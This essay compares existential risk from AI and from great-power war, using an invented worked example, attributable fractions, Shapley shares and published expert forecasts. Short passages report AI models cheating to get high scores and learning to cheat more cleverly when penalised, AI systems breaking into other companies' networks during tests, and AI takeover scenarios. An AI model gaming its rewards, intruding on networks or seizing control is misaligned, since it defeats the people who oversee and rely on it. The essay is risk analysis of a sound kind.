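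Estimating a risk factor's size works less well when the factor raises some risks and lowers others. Large nuclear arsenals may make a great-power war less likely to start but much worse if it does. Economic growth can pay for both better vaccines and more dangerous research. The estimate can also depend on how the factor disappears. If mutual trust ended the danger of great-power war, governments would probably cooperate more on AI and pandemics. But if one state ended it by conquering the rest, lasting tyranny would become more likely.

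## Whether AI and war can be ranked as separate risks

Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from AI at 10%, a hundred times his 0.1% estimate for nuclear war. But he thinks existential risk would be 1.7 percentage points lower without great-power war, a reduction about a sixth the size of his AI figure. That reduction includes AI disasters and pandemics that a more peaceful world would avoid, whereas the 0.1% covers only catastrophes that nuclear weapons would cause.

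Someone who calls AI or war "the larger risk" may mean that it is more likely to do the final damage, that removing it would lower the total risk more, or that extra effort spent on it, such as another researcher or another million dollars, would lower the total risk more. Which risk ranks higher can depend on the meaning used, even if everyone agrees on the underlying probabilities.

### One example, three rankings

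Suppose the chance of a great-power war this century is 20%, but would be 12% if countries did not compete over AI. Also suppose that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is 5% in a century without such a war and 15% in a century with one. In another 1% of wars, the fighting itself causes an existential catastrophe. These numbers are invented to show how the two risks compare under each meaning of "larger".

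The chance of a catastrophe in which AI does the final damage is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7.0%

The chance that war causes the final damage is 0.2 × 1% = 0.2%, which brings the total for AI and war to 7.2%. By this measure, the risk from AI, at 7%, is 35 times the risk from war.

Removing war would leave only the 5% risk from AI in peacetime, a reduction of 2.2 points. That is 11 times the damage from war itself, because it includes AI catastrophes that would happen only because of a war. Removing AI would eliminate the 7.0 points of risk from AI and also lower the chance of war to 12%, which would cut the damage from war itself to 0.12 points. The total reduction would be about 7.1 points.

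These reductions in risk depend on what "removing" means. If engineers made AI safe but countries still competed over it, the chance of war would stay at 20% and total risk would fall by 7.0 points. If peace came from trust between governments, they might also develop AI more carefully, and the peacetime risk might fall from 5% to 4%. Ending war would then reduce total risk by 3.2 points instead of 2.2. Ord's guess includes indirect effects of this kind.

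### Why the shares add up to more than the whole

The reductions in risk from removing AI alone and from removing war alone add up to 9.3 points, although the total risk is 7.2. The sum is 2.1 points higher because it counts catastrophes that need both causes twice, since removing either cause prevents them. Most of these are AI disasters that a war makes possible, and a few are fatal wars that competition over AI provokes.

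Epidemiologists meet the same problem with attributable fractions. The attributable fraction of a disease is the share of cases that would not have occurred without a given exposure:

(rate with the exposure − rate without it) / rate with the exposure

In 1979, E. Cuyler Hammond and colleagues published death rates from lung cancer among American asbestos workers and comparable men. Each year lung cancer killed about 11 in 100,000 men who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 58 who only worked with asbestos, 123 who only smoked and 602 who did both. Among men with both exposures, smoking accounts for (602 − 58)/602, or 90%, of the deaths, and asbestos for (602 − 123)/602, or 80%. Both fractions are correct, and they add up to 170% because avoiding either exposure would have prevented most of these deaths.

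In the AI example, the attributable fraction is 98% for AI and 31% for war. Preventing war would therefore remove nearly a third of the risk, though a minister who heard that 98% of the risk was due to AI might conclude that diplomacy could remove only 2%. An attributable fraction is the share of the risk that would disappear if one cause were removed and nothing else changed, so it makes no sense to draw the fractions as slices of a pie.

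#### Dividing the overlap

Some purposes require shares of risk that add up to the total. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing the earnings of a group whose members achieve more together than alone. It adds the members one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each member the average amount it adds to the group's earnings.

In a world that starts with neither danger, AI adds 5.0 points if it comes first, and war then adds 2.2. If war comes first, it adds 0.12 points, and AI then adds 7.08. The average for AI is (5.0 + 7.08)/2, or about 6.0, and for war it is (2.2 + 0.12)/2, or about 1.2. These averages are the Shapley shares, and they add up to 7.2.

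The Shapley method splits the overlap equally by convention, and the resulting shares depend on how finely the causes are divided. If a disaster needs both a war and an advanced AI model, each gets half. If an analyst instead counts the AI model's chips and algorithms as separate causes, and the disaster needs both, AI gets two thirds. Shapley shares are useful for keeping accounts consistent, but they don't determine what anyone should do.

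### Where extra effort helps most

In the example, halving the chance of war saves 1.1 points, while cutting the danger from AI by a tenth saves 0.7. War is therefore the better cause if the two cost the same. But halving the chance of a great-power war would be extremely hard, and nobody has a reliable way to do it.

Cutting the chance of war by a tenth lowers the total risk by only about 0.2 percentage points. To achieve the same reduction, a given effort has to cut the chance of war by roughly three times as large a proportion as it would cut the danger from AI.

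| | AI | War |
|---|---|---|
| Final damage | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Saved by removing it | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Shapley share | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Saved by cutting it by a tenth | 0.7 | 0.2 |

(All figures are percentage points, out of a total of 7.2.)

80,000 Hours' *Great power war* repeats Clare's guess that the chance of conflict is at least ten times harder to reduce than the chance of a biological catastrophe. If it were also ten times harder to reduce than the danger from AI, the effort that cut the danger from AI by a tenth would cut the chance of war by only a hundredth. That effort would lower risk by 0.7 percentage points if spent on AI and by about 0.02 if spent on war. AI may well be harder to make safe than biotechnology, though, so this comparison probably overstates the advantage of working on AI.

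The ranking also depends on how many people already work on each risk. 80,000 Hours estimates very roughly that 13,000 people in American government, think tanks and universities work on the most important questions about great-power war, compared with about 400 people in an older estimate for existential risks from AI. If people in both fields did the easiest work first, the next person probably adds more in the smaller one. Someone who would be two or three times as effective at preventing war might still reasonably work on that, and an expert on Chinese foreign policy may have little to offer an AI laboratory.

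### What the expert estimates count

Published estimates usually concern final damage, and they define catastrophe differently. Ord includes any permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, even if people survive. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked about narrower events. Its 169 participants included specialists in individual dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

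Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives median estimates from a forecasting tournament of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, which were 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Participants also estimated the risk of extinction from nuclear war, and of catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.07%), but that nuclear weapons were more likely to cause the lesser catastrophe (4% against about 2%). These rankings are consistent, because nuclear war could kill a billion people by means that everyone understands, but killing the last few million that way would be difficult.

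The experts rated AI the greater risk at both levels, but AI specialists estimated the AI risk and nuclear specialists estimated the nuclear risk, so comparing the figures is partly a comparison of how two professions judge risk.

A smaller project had 22 people who disagreed about AI work through their differences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The project counted extinction and unrecoverable collapse as existential catastrophes, but not a lasting dystopia. The worried group's estimate is more than 160 times the sceptical group's, a much larger difference than the choice between removal and Shapley shares could make.

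Past accuracy does little to help choose between them. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no correlation between how well people had done on those questions and how worried they were about the long run. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Low estimates of danger made in 2022 are out of date if they relied partly on expecting slow progress. But fast progress alone doesn't show that the worried group was right about what powerful AI would do.

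#### The estimates of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts returned to the question in May and June 2026, this time under different assumptions about the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. In the rapid scenario, the same experts put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 15%.

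The institute also calculated what share of the total risk each expert assigned to AI. The median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Dividing 2% by 30% suggests a total of around 7% in the slow scenario, which leaves about 5 points for everything except AI, much the same as in the rapid scenario. Dividing medians gives only an approximate total, but almost all of the added risk in the rapid scenario seems to fall under AI. This could mean that the experts expect rapid AI progress to cause few additional wars on that scale, or that they would call such a war AI-related.

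Two researchers give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will exterminate humanity at over 10%, as Biddle reported in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that his estimate covers a decade. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, considers a takeover by AI "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the chance is much lower in practice but still calls the risk exceptionally high.

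Christiano uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth, and a president trying to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die during or soon after a takeover, but he isn't predicting extinction. He also says that any figure is a subjective opinion, because no model or set of comparable past events can supply one.

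| Estimate | What it counts | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | Nuclear war: 0.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Nuclear war: 0.07% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over a tenth of humanity killed, by 2100 | About 2% | Nuclear war: 4% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI | Over a tenth of humanity killed, by 2100 | 2% | – |
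| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI | Over a tenth of humanity killed, by 2100 | 10% | Any cause: 15% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% | – |
| Christiano, 2026 | Takeover, if developers go as fast as they can | About 50% | – |

#### Estimates of war

Forecasts of war have the same problem of definition. Forecasters can start from the historical rate of about two great-power wars a century over the past 500 years. If that rate had stayed constant, the chance of avoiding such a war for the roughly 80 years since 1945 would have been about 20%. A chance that low suggests that great-power war has become rarer, but doesn't prove it. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three.

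In March 2023, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave 2048 as the median date of the next great-power war, but only a 20% chance of a third world war before 2050. The world-war question required more than ten million deaths, while the great-power question required little more than news media describing two of the ten largest military spenders as being at war. A clash that sank a few ships might therefore count as a great-power war but fall far short of a world war. In June 2023, an aggregated forecast put the chance of war between the United States and China before 2035 at 17%. All these forecasts predate the AI developments that most worry people today.

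### Forecasts that link AI and war

To compare the two dangers by how much removing each would reduce risk, we need to know how likely an AI catastrophe is with and without a great-power war. We can't work this out from separate totals for each danger. In the worked example, the overall AI risk is 7% and the chance of war is 20%. Those totals are consistent with an AI risk of 5% in peace and 15% in war, 7% in both, or 8.75% in peace and zero in war. Ending war would lower the total risk of catastrophe by 2.2 percentage points in the first case and 0.2 in the second, but raise it by about 1.6 in the third.

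Public forecasts of this kind are scarce. The 2026 expert panel came close by making its estimates conditional on the speed of AI progress, but its question about catastrophes from any cause did not separate war from pandemics and other causes. Its question about smaller disasters was more relevant. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected this to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

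Other projects study the link starting from the risk of war. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, a joint study by the Institute for Security and Technology and Metaculus, asked professional forecasters whether the United States or China would put a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028. Their answers would show how likely one dangerous condition is, but estimating how much that condition raises the chance of war would take a further forecast.

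The US Council on Foreign Relations asked foreign-policy experts a more direct question in its survey *AI and the Next Global Order*. The survey describes four futures, which differ in how concentrated AI capability is and how coherent its governance is, and asks experts to rank them from most stabilising to most destabilising. It defines stability partly as the likelihood of great-power conflict. The ranking can show which future experts consider most destabilising, but not whether they think war is twice as likely in it or only slightly more likely.

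The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* draws on a late-2025 survey of nearly 450 strategists and foresight specialists. The futures they described include a war over Taiwan that threatens to become a world war, and AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. The survey does not show that any respondent thought one would cause the other.

### The case for putting AI first

The simplest argument for ranking AI first is that it could go wrong without a war. In the example, 5.0 of the 7.2 points remain in a peaceful century. Companies would still compete for customers, and training methods would still have faults. Christiano thinks that current methods produce AI models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. A treaty between the United States and China would help with that only by giving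 researchers more time.

AI also seems more likely than war to leave no survivors. Leaders fighting a war have every reason to stop before they kill everybody, including themselves, but a superintelligence that did not depend on people would not need to stop. This is why forecasters give AI a much higher chance than nuclear war of causing extinction, even when they consider both very unlikely.

The rapid scenario also looks more plausible now than it did a few years ago. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, the 10% estimate is more relevant than the 2% one.

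But part of the risk people attribute to AI may come from rivalry. Christiano's estimate of about 50% applies to development at full speed, and fear of a rival is one of the main reasons a government would choose that pace. Someone can accept his estimate and still think that improving relations with China is among the best ways to reduce the risk.

### The case for putting war first

In September 2026, Sam Biddle argued on the news site The Intercept that politicians, the press and the technology industry had become fixated on rogue AI while ignoring a near-disaster, when the false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship nearly led American forces to board it. Biddle believes that incident could have ended in human extinction. He finds accounts of how a language model could end humanity vague, whether they involve a new pathogen or thousands of agents attacking infrastructure. AI companies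 had disclosed that their systems broke into other companies' networks during tests, but Biddle thinks observers were too quick to see bad intentions. He compares the break-ins to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it.

Singer (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that researchers and policymakers worry so much about AI launching nuclear weapons that they neglect more realistic threats.

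This position has strengths. Every step is possible with existing weapons and other existing technology, great powers have fought many times, and people have already made the kind of mistake that could start a war. Better checks on military intelligence would also be worth having whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

It is weaker as a claim about extinction, because each step from boarding a ship to human extinction is uncertain. Suppose boarding the ship would have had a one-in-ten chance of starting a great-power war, and that 1% of such wars are fatal to humanity, as in the example. The incident would then have carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction. That is an appalling risk to run over one ship's cargo, and ten such incidents would carry a risk of about 1%. Even that is well below the risk Hubinger and Christiano expect from AI.

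Rendall and colleagues also point out in their reply to Fearon that being vague doesn't make a danger unlikely. The danger from rogue AI is also less vague than Biddle suggests. According to Christiano, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but it mainly lacked AI that saw people as obstacles and had the ambition to take over completely.

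The ship incident also fits poorly with ranking war above AI. If it had led to war, the war would have done the damage, but there would have been no false report without the chatbot. In the worked example, the chance of war is 20%, and competition over AI accounts for 8 percentage points of that. Someone who mainly wants to prevent war therefore has a strong reason to care about AI.

### Whether separate rankings mislead

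Some forecasters on the 2026 panel doubted that AI could be treated as a separate risk, because they thought it was becoming so entangled with every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others replied that the main dangers apart from AI remain substantial on their own. Forecasters who see AI as part of every catastrophe will attribute more of the total risk to it than the others do, even if both groups expect the same disasters.

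Rendall and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from the race, since a policy that slowed it would reduce both dangers. In the example, ending competition over AI would lower the chance of war to 12%, which would reduce the total risk by about 0.9 percentage points. If it also lowered the peacetime AI risk from 5% to 4%, the total reduction would be about 1.8 points. An official responsible only for war, or only for AI, would see just part of that benefit and might think the policy was not worthwhile.

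That is a good reason to judge policies by their effect on total risk, but not to stop separating the dangers altogether. A foundation still has to decide whether to hire an alignment researcher or pay for talks between retired generals, and it can't do so without some idea of how much risk would remain if each succeeded.

### When the order survives and when it reverses

With only two dangers, ranking them by how much risk removing each would eliminate amounts to comparing the risk each poses alone. In the example, removing AI leaves the 0.12% risk from war alone, while removing war leaves the 5% risk from AI alone, so removing AI reduces the total risk more. The overlap doesn't affect the order, because removing either danger eliminates it. Shapley shares always give the same order, with the same gap between the two dangers.

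So even if war made an AI catastrophe ten times more likely, AI would still rank first by removal as long as AI in peacetime was more dangerous than war in a world without AI. The ranking by final damage can differ, as the table shows. Each row changes one assumption in the example.

| Assumption | Final damage: AI | Final damage: war | Saved by removing AI | Saved by removing war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
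| Original example | 7.0 | 0.2 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| AI risk in peacetime is only 0.05% | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Half of wars are catastrophic by themselves | 7.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| AI risk in wartime is only 3% | 4.6 | 0.2 | 4.7 | −0.2 |

If AI is almost safe in peacetime, war ranks narrowly above AI when each is judged by how much removing it would reduce the total risk, even though AI does 15 times as much of the final damage. Anyone who thinks people could lose control of AI only through wartime haste should therefore put preventing war first. The sceptics who gave AI a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe are also close to the point where the order changes, unless they think war is even less likely to cause one.

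The row in which half of wars are catastrophic by themselves fits a lower standard of catastrophe, such as the death of a tenth of humanity. War then ranks first on both measures. The ranking can also reverse when people count expected deaths. A 20% chance of a war that kills 100 million people means 20 million expected deaths. A 0.25% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive gives the same number. The worried experts' estimates are far above 0.25%, and some of the sceptics' are below it.

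The last row covers the case where war makes AI safer, for example by cutting off Taiwan's chip supply. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, cites an estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with Taiwan's leading chipmaker, TSMC, and a much gloomier prediction that world production of microprocessors could fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. If the delay to AI development brought the wartime risk from AI below 4% in the example, ending war would raise the total existential risk. War would still be undesirable because it would kill enormous numbers of people.

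If the two risks are ranked by how much good extra work on each would do, their order can reverse even if neither danger changes. A workable plan to keep a crisis over Taiwan from escalating might do more good than another year of alignment research. Once governments had adopted the plan, the next million dollars might do more good if spent on AI risk.
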